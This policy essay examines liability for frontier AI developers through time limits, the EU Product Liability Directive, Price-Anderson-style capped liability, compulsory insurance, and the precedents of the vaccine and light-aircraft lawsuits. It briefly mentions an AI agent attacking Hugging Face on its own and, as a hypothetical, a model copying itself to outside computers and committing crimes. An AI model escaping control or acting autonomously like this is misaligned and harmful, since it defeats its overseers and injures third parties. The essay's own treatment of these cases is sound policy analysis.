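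A long repose period weakens deterrence less than one might expect, because companies give less weight to distant costs. Suppose a product causes the same expected damages every year indefinitely, and its maker discounts future costs by 10% a year. The share of the total, in present value, that falls after a deadline of *T* years is

*1 / 1.1ᵀ*

An 18-year limit removes 18% of the expected damages, a ten-year limit 39% and a five-year limit 62%. In the invented case from the first section, a developer that leaves out the $40 million safeguard faces $100 million of expected damages under negligence. It will buy the safeguard only if at least 40% of those damages fall before the deadline. It would therefore buy the safeguard under an 18-year or ten-year limit, but not under a five-year limit, which leaves 38%.

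### Whether the argument fits AI

The argument is weak for hosted models, which run on computers the developer controls. Developers often retire these models within a few years and can patch or withdraw them at any time. A developer that keeps an old model running does so by choice and can charge current customers for the risk.

However, a model's work may stay in use long after the developer has retired the model. Code that a hosted model wrote in 2027, for example, could leave a security hole in a hospital's computers until 2040. The developer cannot recall that code, just as an aircraft maker cannot recall a plane, but the hospital will have had 13 years to check it.

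Open-weight models are more like aircraft, because the developer can't recall them and may earn nothing from later copies. But years without reported harm are weaker evidence of safety for a model than for an aircraft. An old aircraft still does roughly what its designer intended, whereas someone could retrain a harmless five-year-old model for hacking and connect it to tools that did not exist when it was released.

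Criminals will usually prefer newer, more capable models, so the danger from an old one may shrink quickly. If it does, few claims would arrive late and a time limit would save the developer little. If old models remain dangerous, a time limit would save the developer more, but the people those models harm would bear the loss. The developer's best chance to prevent that harm comes before it publishes the weights, and the prospect of paying damages in the ninth year still gives it some reason to be careful then.

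A faithful copy of the 1994 Act would also give developers only limited protection, because people who were not aboard can sue at any time. The closest equivalent for AI would be people who were not using the model, such as the victims of a cyberattack. The time limit would then apply mainly to customers and users, who can at least choose a newer model.

### The limits on offer

The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act gives third parties no such exception. Its strict liability for open-weight models covers harm that occurs within five years of release. Victims have six years to sue from when they discovered the injury, or should have discovered it, so a disaster in the fourth year could lead to a lawsuit in the tenth. The Act sets no end date for hosted models.

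The drafting leaves some doubt about the five-year limit. Another clause makes frontier developers strictly liable for all catastrophic harm their models cause and sets no time limit. A victim injured in the sixth year could argue that this general rule still applies to published weights. The developer would reply that the five-year limit would then have almost no effect, and the developer's reading seems better.

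Europe has a longer limit for products of every kind. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, and it counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date from 9 December because the original wording would have left products launched that day under neither the old directive nor the new one.

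Under the directive, the right to compensation expires ten years after a product reaches the market, or 25 years if a personal injury was slow to appear. Victims must start proceedings before then, whereas the American aircraft law requires only that the accident happen within its time limit. Under the directive, victims must also sue within three years of when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The three-year period therefore doesn't start while a victim can't tell whose model was involved, but the ten-year limit still applies.

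The directive addresses the complaint about later standards more directly than a time limit does, because two of its rules protect developers from hindsight without rejecting claims merely for being late. Under the first, a better product that appears later does not by itself make an earlier one defective. Under the second, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product, although member states may remove this defence for some products.

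Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, with exclusions for professional property and data. A company in Hugging Face's position would get nothing, and neither would someone who lost only money to an AI-assisted fraud. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member argued that the EU's AI Act was enough.

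The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) exempts free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity. Its introductory notes explain that posting such software in an open repository does not in itself count as commercial supply. A university could probably publish a model without becoming liable. A company that gave weights away to attract customers to its paid services would probably not be exempt, because the directive also covers products that businesses supply free of charge. Some open-weight licences restrict how people may use a model, so a court might also doubt whether the model was free software. A business that builds an exempt model into a product it sells is liable for the model's defects.

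### What should restart the clock

The Ninth Circuit's *McAuliffe v. Robinson Helicopter Co* (2026) shows how much a time limit can depend on what counts as new. A helicopter delivered in 2000 broke up over Hawaii in April 2019, four months after it received a new rotor hub and blades identical to the originals. Two of the three judges held that the new parts still had their own 18-year period. The third thought that an earlier ruling required a material change for a new period to start. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Robinson Helicopter Company, Inc. v. Mirna McAuliffe* (2026) shows that Justice Elena Kagan gave the manufacturer until 13 October 2026 to ask for a review.

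The majority's rule would make little sense for software. Anyone can replace a copy of a model with an identical one at almost no cost, and if each replacement restarted the time limit, the original developer's liability might never end. A legislature writing a time limit for AI should therefore require a real change before the limit restarts, as the dissenting judge did.

The change should also be related to the harm. *In re Bell Helicopter Services Inc. and Bell Helicopter Textron Inc*, a Supreme Court of Texas case, concerned a 20-year-old helicopter brought down by a loose engine panel. The pilot's family blamed a missing warning in the flight manual. The manufacturer had issued 15 sets of revisions to the manual, but none changed the instruction about the panel, and the court held that they did not restart the clock. Likewise, an update that improves a model's translations should not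 revive an expired claim about its medical advice.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, complicates this approach because it can slightly change millions of parameters at once. Nobody can identify the one that caused the harm as they could a faulty bolt. The European directive looks at what a change does. A "substantial modification" creates a new product with a new ten-year period, and an AI system's own continued learning can count as one. Where product safety law has no test of its own, a modification is substantial if it

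- changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee; and
- creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the existing one or increases the risk.

Under this approach, a substantially new version of a model would get its own time limit, and the old version would keep its original one. Fine-tuning a model to write in a company's house style would not restart the time limit, but training it to stop refusing dangerous requests could. Adding tools could also restart it, because a chatbot that gains the ability to run code on other people's computers poses a new hazard even if its weights are unchanged.

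Under the foresight condition, if a developer's risk assessment predicts that others will remove the model's safeguards, a company that later removes them can argue that its modification was not substantial. This would give developers a reason to leave likely modifications out of their risk assessments. A better rule for AI would depend only on whether the change made the harm more likely.

### One model under three deadlines

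Suppose a developer publishes a frontier model's weights in January 2027 as part of its business. In June 2029, another firm fine-tunes the model to control industrial equipment and publishes the altered weights under its own name. In March 2033, an agent using the altered model mismanages a waterworks, and 120 people die.

| Rule | Can families sue the original developer? | Can they sue the firm that modified the model? |
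|---|---|---|
| Five years (ARCH Act) | Not under strict liability, which ended in January 2032 | Yes, if the firm is itself a frontier developer |
| Ten years (EU directive) | Yes, until at least January 2037 | Yes, until June 2039 if the modification was substantial |
| 18 years (aircraft-style law) | Yes | Yes |

Under the ARCH Act, the firm's own five-year period lasts until June 2034. But if the firm is a small company that adapted someone else's model, the Act doesn't cover it, and nobody is strictly liable for the 120 deaths. The families could still sue either company under ordinary tort law, if the state's deadlines allowed it.

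The European directive allows both companies to be held liable, although each has a defence. The firm can try to prove that the defect lay in a part of the model its changes did not affect. The developer can try to prove that the defect probably arose after it published the weights. That defence may fail if the developer authorised the modification, and a court would have to decide whether an open licence that lets anyone alter the model counts as authorisation.

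An 18-year rule copied from the aircraft law would protect the original developer from claims over accidents after January 2045, and the firm from claims over accidents caused by its changes after June 2047. The 2033 disaster falls before both dates. Even if it had happened in 2050, the families of people who only drank the water could still sue, because those victims were the equivalent of people on the ground in an aircraft accident. But the waterworks' operator, as a user of the model, could not then recover its own losses.

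## The case for capped liability and compulsory insurance, as for nuclear power

The families in the waterworks disaster might sue in time, win, and still go unpaid, because they can collect only what the developer and its insurers have. A larger catastrophe could cost more than any company owns. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts the direct health losses from Covid-19 at more than $10 trillion in the United States alone. So even if the law sets no limit on liability, bankruptcy limits what a developer pays. Some scholars and insurers would have lawmakers set a cap instead, as Congress did for nuclear power. A developer would owe damages up to that cap even if it had been careful, and it would have to carry insurance to cover them.

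### Which developers could pay

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, asked which developers could survive a $20 billion judgment, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, because they owned little besides algorithms and their staff's know-how, which creditors can't easily sell.

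OpenAI and Anthropic fell in between. Neither made a profit, so victims would have depended on investors putting in more money just after a disaster. These judgements are based on figures from mid-2025, and Trout warned that the startups' finances could improve or worsen sharply.

Nobody could pay for the worst harms from frontier AI. American property and casualty insurers together hold about $1.1 trillion of capital against unexpected losses, a small fraction of what the COVID-19 pandemic cost.

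### How the Price-Anderson Act works

In the 1950s, utilities were unwilling to build nuclear plants while a single accident could ruin them. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which now lets the government extend the arrangement to new reactors until the end of 2065. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains how it works. If a reactor harms the public, its owner bears all the liability, even if a supplier's faulty part was to blame. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must also give up most legal defences. The money then comes in layers:

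| Layer | Who pays | Most it provides for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The plant's insurers | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | Owners of all 95 large reactors, in equal shares | $15.0 billion, or $15.8 billion with a surcharge |
| Anything more | Whoever Congress decides | Nothing until Congress votes |

The first layer is the most liability insurance a plant can buy on the market, so it grows as insurers offer more. Reactor owners pay nothing into the second layer until an accident exhausts the first. They then pay up to $158 million for each reactor, plus a possible 5% surcharge, but no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year. Victims of the worst accident might therefore wait more than six years for the last of the money.

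The industry's liability ends at about $16.3 billion. Congress must approve any further payment under a special procedure, and the Act does not say where the money would come from. Trout and colleagues therefore overstate what the government has promised when they describe it as covering the third layer.

No accident has come close to testing this system. The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania produced the most claims, and insurers paid about $71 million in today's dollars. The second layer of coverage has never paid anything, and Congress has never had to vote on further compensation.

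Critics call the cap a hidden subsidy. Suppose a reactor has one chance in 100,000 each year of causing $90 billion of damage. Its expected harm is $900,000 a year, of which the industry would pay $163,000 under the cap. The other $737,000 would fall on victims or taxpayers and is not included in the price of electricity. The real figure depends on the chance of a severe accident, which is hard to estimate because such accidents are rare.

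The size of the subsidy also depends on what the Act is compared with. A utility worth $5 billion could not pay for a $90 billion accident, with or without a cap, and the shared layer gives victims three times what that utility owns. Supporters mean this when they say the Act guarantees compensation. Critics compare the Act with a system in which owners pay for all the damage. The Fukushima disaster of 2011, which involved three reactors, has cost the Japanese public more than $90 billion, while the Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar American accident would be capped at $47.8 billion.

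The Act's size threshold also leaves a gap, because operators of reactors below 100 megawatts pay nothing into the second layer. NuScale has designed a plant with up to six reactors of 77 megawatts each, and a single policy of at most $74 million would cover all six. An AI law that applied only above a certain amount of computing could likewise encourage developers to build several models just under the threshold.

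### The same bargain for frontier developers

Before he joined the insurance business, Trout proposed a version of this law for AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). The law would cover "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute might define them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the involvement of biological or nuclear weapons, or the harm to critical infrastructure.

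For these events, the developer's liability to third parties would be strict, exclusive and capped. The developer could still argue that a claimant had wrongfully caused the loss or failed to limit it. Exclusive liability means victims could sue only the developer, so insurers would have less litigation to pay for and would not cover several defendants for the same accident. Exclusive-liability laws usually let the developer recover money afterwards from a careless business customer, but the Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act would forbid this.

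A liability cap normally weakens a developer's incentive to take care, but Trout argues that a cap would strengthen that incentive if lawmakers set it well above what the developer could pay and required the developer to insure up to that amount. The developer would then face a larger bill than it does without the cap and the insurance requirement.

Suppose the developer in the invented case could earn $80 million from its model instead of $60 million. It still has $500 million of assets and might cause $1 billion of harm. If it is strictly liable but uninsured, it expects to pay $20 million in damages with the $40 million safeguard and $50 million without it. Its expected profit is $20 million with the safeguard and $30 million without it, so it leaves the safeguard out.

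Now suppose a law caps liability at $800 million and requires the developer to insure the full amount. An insurer that can see whether a model has the safeguard charges $32 million for the safe model and $80 million for the unsafe one. The developer earns $8 million from a safe release and nothing from an unsafe one, so it buys the safeguard. Without a cap, insurance for the full $1 billion would cost $40 million, and the developer would only break even on a safe release.

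A cap slightly above the developer's assets would not be enough. With a $600 million cap, the safeguard would save $36 million in premiums, less than it costs. The cap has to exceed about $667 million for the developer to adopt the safeguard.

Trout suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would discourage development without making developers more careful. He offers this figure as an example and does not derive it. The figure is ten times his later estimate of what commercial insurers could cover for one company, so most of the money would have to come from other sources.

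He gives three reasons for making insurance compulsory. A company that would go bankrupt in a catastrophe has no reason to insure against damages it would never pay. If insurance were voluntary, the riskiest developers would want it most, which would drive up the price for the rest. Developers may also misjudge their own risk, and the company that moves fastest is likely to be one that underestimates the danger. A premium makes that company pay now for an accident it doesn't expect.

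### What insurers will cover

Compulsory insurance requires insurers willing to cover AI developers. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, surveys the market in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Fathom, the group behind California's SB 813, funded the study. The study cites an October 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Anthropic, meanwhile, agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds.

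Insurers have also been removing AI from the ordinary policies that businesses buy:

- In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that the insurer W.R. Berkley wanted to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI.
- On 1 January 2026, a standard exclusion for generative AI took effect. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy wording for much of the American industry, had written it.
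- On 23 April 2026, *The Information* reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage.
- On 10 July 2026, the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents.

More than 60 insurance groups have filed for such exclusions, but some may never use them. AIG secured the option but said it had no current plans to use it. The exclusions also mostly affect businesses that use AI, so they are weaker evidence about developers.

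Insurers are nervous about covering AI because they usually can't see which models a customer runs or how carefully it runs them. They also rely on customers having accidents at different times, and a flaw in one popular model could produce thousands of claims in the same week. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues.

Policies without an exclusion may or may not cover AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) distinguishes losses that a policy expressly covers from "silent" ones, where the policy was written without AI in mind. Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* points out that most cyber policies require an unauthorised human intruder or malicious code that a human deployed. An agent that attacks on its own, as in the break-in at Hugging Face, does not clearly meet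 either condition.

Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent, meaning that policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude it. Some people in the industry think such warnings are overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. AIUC sells such products, with limits of up to $50 million. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two leading scholars of insurance law, argued in May 2026 that a dedicated AI insurance market will develop as the cyber insurance market did. In June 2026, the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines.

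Even if they are right, cover of $50 million or $300 million is a tiny fraction of a $200 billion cap. Congress dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power by requiring only as much private insurance as the market offered, and an AI law could do the same. Nearly all the compensation for a catastrophe would then come from the layers above that insurance.

### Making developers insure one another

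Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal for shared residual liability, under which other frontier developers would pay any compensation that a bankrupt developer could not. Victims would get more, and each developer would have a reason to watch its rivals and help them avoid accidents.

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Rune Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes that developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. The mutual would set safety standards, review incidents and pay for safety research that all its members could use. All three authors work at AIUC. Like Ball, they doubt that courts can manage frontier risks, partly because most lawsuits settle without any expert investigation of what went wrong.

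Mutual insurers have promoted safety before. The first American fire mutual, which Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, encouraged people to build in brick and improved firefighters' equipment, as Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* recounts. Nuclear operators also have a mutual, whose members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute went to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

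That institute had advantages an AI mutual would lack. Its members had just lived through Three Mile Island, and Trout concedes that they did not regulate themselves effectively until the accident. A federal regulator could also already shut them down.

There are far fewer frontier developers than reactors. The 95 large reactors can raise $15 billion at $158 million each, but five developers would have to pay $3 billion each to raise the same amount. If the one that caused the disaster went bankrupt, the other four would owe $3.75 billion each. Large technology companies could afford this, but a startup might not be able to, and the mutual could then lose a second member to bankruptcy.

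If the law required every frontier developer to join, existing members could keep out a newcomer by refusing to insure it or overcharging it. Trout suggests regulating premiums to prevent this. Members who agreed to delay a dangerous model might also face an antitrust suit like the one over the supposed pact to slow AI, unless Congress protected them.

### The government's share

In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposes that frontier developers be required to buy liability insurance, that an industry pool absorb recurring losses short of catastrophe, and that the federal government reinsure extreme losses. The pool would cover less severe losses than the one in nuclear power, which exists to pay for disasters, so taxpayers would presumably take on more of the risk.

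CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop in stages. The government would first build a database of AI incidents, and regulators would map which losses businesses can't insure. Congress would need both to decide whether to offer a backstop and how large to make it. Federal money would cover only losses that exceed the industry's own funds. CSIS mentions one possible structure, with about $500 million of private cover and a pool in the low tens of billions.

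The law would need a precise trigger. Reactors are in known places and a meltdown is easy to recognize, but a faulty model might cause damage at thousands of businesses at once, and lawyers could argue over whether this was one event or many. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to losses of about $1.4 billion, before settling in January 2024. CSIS therefore wants the statute to define in advance the type of failure, the size of loss and the official who certifies the event.

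CSIS argues that the government backstop would cost nothing if private insurance turns out to be enough, because it would never pay out. But a developer that expects the government to cover the largest losses has less reason to prevent them, whether or not a disaster ever happens. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the federal terrorism insurance programme, which Congress created after the September 2001 attacks, has had this effect.

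Supporters of a government backstop reply that the government is already the insurer of last resort, because it would almost certainly help the victims of a national disaster. Developers get that protection free. An explicit promise to cover such losses would let the government charge developers for it and require security measures or disclosure in return. The government could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of dangerous capabilities, which no private company could run. This is a good argument for a backstop that developers pay for, but Congress would have to resist the industry's requests to lower the price.

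A legislature that waits for an AI disaster may also have to write its backstop in a hurry, when developers can most easily demand generous terms. The government faced similar urgency after the 2001 attacks, when insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which grounded airlines and stopped large building projects until it stepped in.

### Whether insurers would make AI safer

Insurance can make people careless, since somebody else pays for their accidents. Insurers counteract this by inspecting customers, charging risky ones more and refusing to cover the riskiest. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines when these efforts more than offset the carelessness.

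In research on pollution, insurance seems to have reduced catastrophic spills, such as leaks from underground storage tanks, but it did little good or made matters worse for small, frequent pollution. Insurers also examine policies above about $100 million far more closely, so they would closely scrutinize a few frontier developers with very large policies.

Strict liability also gives insurers a stronger reason to prevent accidents, because victims can claim without proving carelessness. If victims had to prove it, an insurer could save money by helping its customer hide the evidence instead.

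Trout therefore recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophic accidents, ideally from a single specialised insurer or a mutual, which could fund safety research without competitors copying the results for free. Developers could not meet the requirement with a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because this moves money within the same company and adds no outsider with a reason to object. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered captives. Trout sees less need to require insurance for everyday errors, because customers already avoid unreliable products.

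He has also changed his mind about why insurance is needed. In 2024 he treated possible bankruptcy as the main reason developers take too little care. He now thinks that competition, overconfidence and underfunded safety research matter at least as much. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for a major accident. If he is right, the insurer's inspections matter more than the size of the cap, and a fund that paid victims without inspecting developers would do little for safety.

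Cyber insurance is the most discouraging precedent. In a 2025 study discussed by CSIS, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, vetted customers only superficially and routinely reimbursed ransoms, which may have helped finance further attacks. CSIS blames the lack of shared incident data and of any way to verify customers' security, and wants licensed verifiers to fill this gap for AI.

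AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* prefers compulsory liability insurance to verifiers that developers choose and pay. Car insurers fund honest crash tests because they lose money if a dangerous car gets a good rating, whereas a verifier has no such stake. However, cyber insurers also had money at stake and were still poor inspectors. A mutual insurer with no competitors would at least not be tempted to win customers by asking fewer questions.

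AI also changes faster than most things that insurers cover. Claims can take a year or more to affect prices, while the length of the tasks an agent can complete alone has been doubling about every four months, according to Trout and colleagues. They want insurers to price policies from tests of the current system. For catastrophes with no history, Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes that the federal government make insurers price severe AI risks, as it already does with hypothetical terrorist attacks. Such exercises work best for dangers that somebody has imagined, and insurers have a much worse record with unforeseen ones.

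Insurers are not good at preventing crime. They can check whether a developer isolates its agents during tests, but they have little influence over a terrorist who wants to make a pathogen. They could still inspect the developer's safeguards against misuse. Insurance might therefore reduce misuse somewhat, but it is a more promising remedy for an agent that escapes on its own.

### Harms that no payment can repair

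Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure against extinction, but they suggest covering smaller disasters that have the same causes. For example, a model might copy itself to outside computers during a test and commit several serious crimes before its developer shut it down. An insurer could cover that loss, and the precautions it required of the developer would also make a permanent loss of control less likely.

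Trout's definition of a critical occurrence includes events that could have been catastrophic but were not. Weil would add punitive damages for these near misses, but some scholars would limit punitive damages because they make liability harder to insure. A legislature that adopted the nuclear model would have to choose between punishing near misses this way and keeping liability easier to insure.

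The government could instead charge developers a premium for risks that no insurer would take. This would act as a tax on risk, and the revenue could fund safety research, but the rate would be hard to set. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) recommends catastrophe bonds, which might help. Investors in such a bond receive interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens, so they demand more interest when they think the risk is higher. A developer could then lower its costs by adopting stricter safety measures. Trout and colleagues doubt that investors would know enough about frontier models to price the bonds well without expensive inspections. The bonds also cannot price the risk of human extinction, because no investors would be left to bear the loss.

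Compulsory insurance could prevent the most harm if developers needed it before they could train or release a model. An insurer that found the risk too great could then stop the project by refusing cover. This would give a private company much the same power as a licensing agency, although voters could not remove its managers. If the insurer were a mutual, owned by the developers it covers, a developer's competitors would have a say in the decision. They would gain from delaying the model but would also have to help pay if it caused a disaster.

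## Whether lawsuits drove vaccines and light aircraft off the market

In June 1984, Connaught Laboratories told the US government that it would take no new orders for its whooping-cough vaccine because it could not buy liability insurance at an acceptable price. The National Research Council's *Vaccine Availability* (1985) reports that Wyeth Laboratories announced its withdrawal the same month, citing the cost of lawsuits and insurance. That left Lederle as the only commercial seller. Regulation's *Vaccines and Product Liability* (1985) warned that the law threatened to make vaccines "sporadically or entirely unavailable", and Congress passed the vaccine Act the following year. Lawmakers made a similar argument for protecting light aircraft manufacturers in 1994, and supporters of liability shields for AI developers make it now.

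### The whooping-cough vaccine

American children usually got the whooping-cough vaccine in a combined shot called DTP, which also protects against diphtheria and tetanus. According to *DTP Vaccine Legislation*, families who blamed the shot for neurological injuries filed 140 suits against its three makers between 1978 and 1984, more than half of them in 1984. The Pink Sheet, a drug-industry newsletter, reported that new suits peaked at 255 in 1986. Vaxopedia's *About Those Lawsuits That Almost Put Vaccine Manufacturers out of Business* (2019) quotes a calculation that plaintiffs in 1984 claimed $1.3 billion, more than 20 times that year's DTP sales.

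Up to then, the makers had paid very little. According to the National Research Council's *Liability for the Production and Sale of Vaccines* (1985), four vaccine companies said they had spent $2 million on settlements in the previous decade and about $1.8 million on legal defence. But they had 166 suits pending in spring 1984, and two verdicts that year showed how much a single case could cost. An Idaho jury awarded $1.1 million to a child on the theory that the maker could have sold a safer DTP vaccine. A Kansas jury awarded $10 million, including $8 million in punitive damages, to a parent who caught polio from a vaccinated child. The makers appealed both verdicts.

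The law was also unclear. Courts had generally held that a properly made vaccine with a proper warning was not defective, but a few had made companies pay for failing to warn families directly, even when a doctor gave the vaccine. In many states the deadline for suing did not run during childhood, so a company could face a claim more than 20 years after the injection. The makers were therefore reasonable to be afraid, although they feared future verdicts more than past ones.

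Liability left Lederle as the only seller, and a manufacturing problem there then caused a shortage. Wyeth kept making vaccine, but Lederle sold it under its own label. Then some of Lederle's batches failed the company's tests. In December 1984, health officials asked doctors to postpone the fourth and fifth doses so that infants could have their first three, according to CDC's *Diphtheria-Tetanus-Pertussis Vaccine Shortage*. They expected supplies to stay tight through most of 1985. Connaught found insurance early that year and resumed sales, and officials later told doctors to give the missed doses.

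The effect on price was larger and lasted longer. *Changing Rules in Tort Law and the Market for Childhood Vaccines* (Manning, 1994) compares the price of DTP with that of DT, the same vaccine without the whooping-cough part. That part adds almost nothing to production costs but attracted most of the lawsuits. In 1975 a dose of DTP cost 73 cents and a dose of DT 71 cents, and the difference hardly changed until 1982. By 1986 the difference was $14.04, nearly 96% of the price of DTP. *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* (Philipson, Sun and Goldman, 2009) reports that DTP's price, including the new tax, fell from $21.26 in 1987 to $7.73 by 1995, while the price of DT rose slightly.

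Manning's method attributes the whole difference to liability, which is probably too much. A congressman asked Lederle's president why a dose that cost 20 cents to make sold for $2.80. According to the Pink Sheet, the president put liability at "30-40%" of sales and also mentioned research and the expense of expanding production. A company with few competitors can also charge more than its costs require. But the price kept rising after Connaught returned in 1985, and its later fall closely tracked the decline in lawsuits. Lederle halved its liability surcharge to $2.62 a dose in January 1988 and said it would keep the rest until suits declined, the Pink Sheet reported. After new DTP suits fell to 50 in 1989, Lederle cut its price until a dose cost 13% less than in 1986, even with the $4.56 tax.

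Higher prices kept some children from getting vaccinated. Manning (1996) estimated that by 1985 the change in liability had reduced the number of children properly immunised with DTP and polio vaccines by about a million. This estimate matters more to the case for a shield than the number of vaccine companies, because a vaccine also protects people who never bought it.

An earlier episode shows that manufacturers may refuse to sell even before anyone sues. In 1976 the government planned to vaccinate nearly the whole population against swine flu. The manufacturers couldn't get affordable insurance and wouldn't carry the risk themselves, partly because there was little time for safety tests. Congress let injured people sue the government instead of the manufacturers, and more than 45 million people received the vaccine. Studies then linked it to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, in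 roughly one recipient in 100,000 or 200,000. By the end of 1983 the government had paid more than $73 million, less than $2 per person vaccinated.

A small surcharge would have covered that bill, but nobody knew in advance how large the bill would be. Private companies might also have paid more because, unlike the government, they would have faced juries. When a new product's risks are poorly understood, uncertainty about liability can stop sales even if the eventual cost is modest.

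### Other reasons vaccine makers quit

Most of the vaccine industry's shrinkage began before the DTP suits. More than half of American vaccine producers stopped production between 1968 and 1977, according to the National Academies' *Economic Aspects of Vaccine Innovation and Manufacturing*. The business was small, with total sales of $170 million in 1982, and a single successful drug sometimes earned more in one year than the whole industry did in several. Vaccines also had weak patent protection. The makers of 27 vaccine products held only two patents on the products themselves.

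*Vaccine Supply* (Danzon and Pereira, 2011) offers a better explanation of the long decline. A vaccine plant is expensive to build and to keep up to regulators' standards, but an extra dose costs little to make. If several companies sell similar vaccines, competition can push the price too low to cover those fixed costs, and all but one or two eventually leave. American vaccine licence records from 1901 to 2003 fit this explanation. Companies were more likely to give up a licence when they had more competitors, and less likely when they were the only supplier.

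Exits from the vaccine market became more frequent after the mid-1960s, when courts began to move towards stricter liability. But Congress had tightened drug regulation in 1962, and the government was also buying more vaccines, often awarding all its business to the lowest bidder. Danzon and Pereira could not separate the effects of these three changes.

The 1986 Act did not restore the vaccine industry to its earlier size. The United States had 26 licensed vaccine manufacturers in 1967 and 12 in 2002. That year, five of the eight vaccines recommended for children each had only one supplier. *Childhood Vaccines*, a 2002 report by the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that a new round of childhood vaccine shortages was largely over but could recur, and that officials were again considering stronger liability protection. Lawsuits therefore explain the withdrawals of 1984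 and much of the rise in DTP's price, but not why so few companies make vaccines.

### The slump in light aircraft

American manufacturers shipped about 18,000 light aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994. The figures below come from GAO's *General Aviation* (2001), AOPA's *Pilot Briefing* and the manufacturers' association GAMA (2003). The 1988 figure follows from GAO's statement that production had fallen 94% in ten years.

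| Year | Aircraft shipped by US makers |
|---|---|
| 1978 | 18,000 |
| 1988 | About 1,100 |
| 1994, when Congress passed the time limit | 928 |
| 2000 | 2,816 |
| 2001 | 2,634 |
| 2002 | 2,214 |

By the end of 1986, Cessna and Beech had closed most of their production lines for single-engine piston aircraft, the small propeller planes that private pilots usually fly. Piper, the third large maker, sought bankruptcy protection. The industry's spending on claims and legal defence grew from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986, according to a study that GAMA commissioned. In 1987 the three companies put their liability costs at between $70,000 and $100,000 for each aircraft they built.

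Most of the money behind that last figure went on accidents in planes the companies had sold years before. An average new single-engine aircraft sold for about $112,000 in 1990, so it can hardly have carried $100,000 of expected claims of its own. Liability costs of $210 million come to about $12,000 per aircraft when divided by 1978 output, but about $190,000 when divided by 1988 output. The slump therefore caused much of the rise in liability costs per plane, which could then have deepened the slump by forcing up prices.

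Several other things reduced demand. GAO's list includes

- recessions in 1980, 1981–82 and 1990–91;
- the repeal of a tax credit that had made aircraft cheaper for businesses;
- higher fuel and maintenance costs; and
- thousands of used aircraft from the 1970s, many of which could fly for 30 years or more.

New planes also offered few improvements over these used ones, and Americans were losing interest in flying. The number of student pilots fell from about 150,000 in 1980 to 96,000 in 1994, and total flying hours fell by 22% between 1985 and 1994. The price of a new plane does not explain why people flew less in the planes they already had, although flying for pleasure grew for part of this period.

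The strongest sign that price mattered is that from 1989 to 1992, Americans registered more new single-engine planes that owners had built from kits than planes from the traditional manufacturers. Many buyers evidently still wanted a new aircraft but would not pay what Cessna's competitors were charging for a finished one.

### The recovery after 1994

Cessna reopened its single-engine piston lines in 1996 and had shipped 3,000 aircraft by the time of GAO's report. One large manufacturer told GAO that its open lawsuits had fallen from around 900 in the early 1980s to about 80. The timing fits the 18-year limit, since manufacturers' liability for aircraft from the peak year of 1978 ended in 1996.

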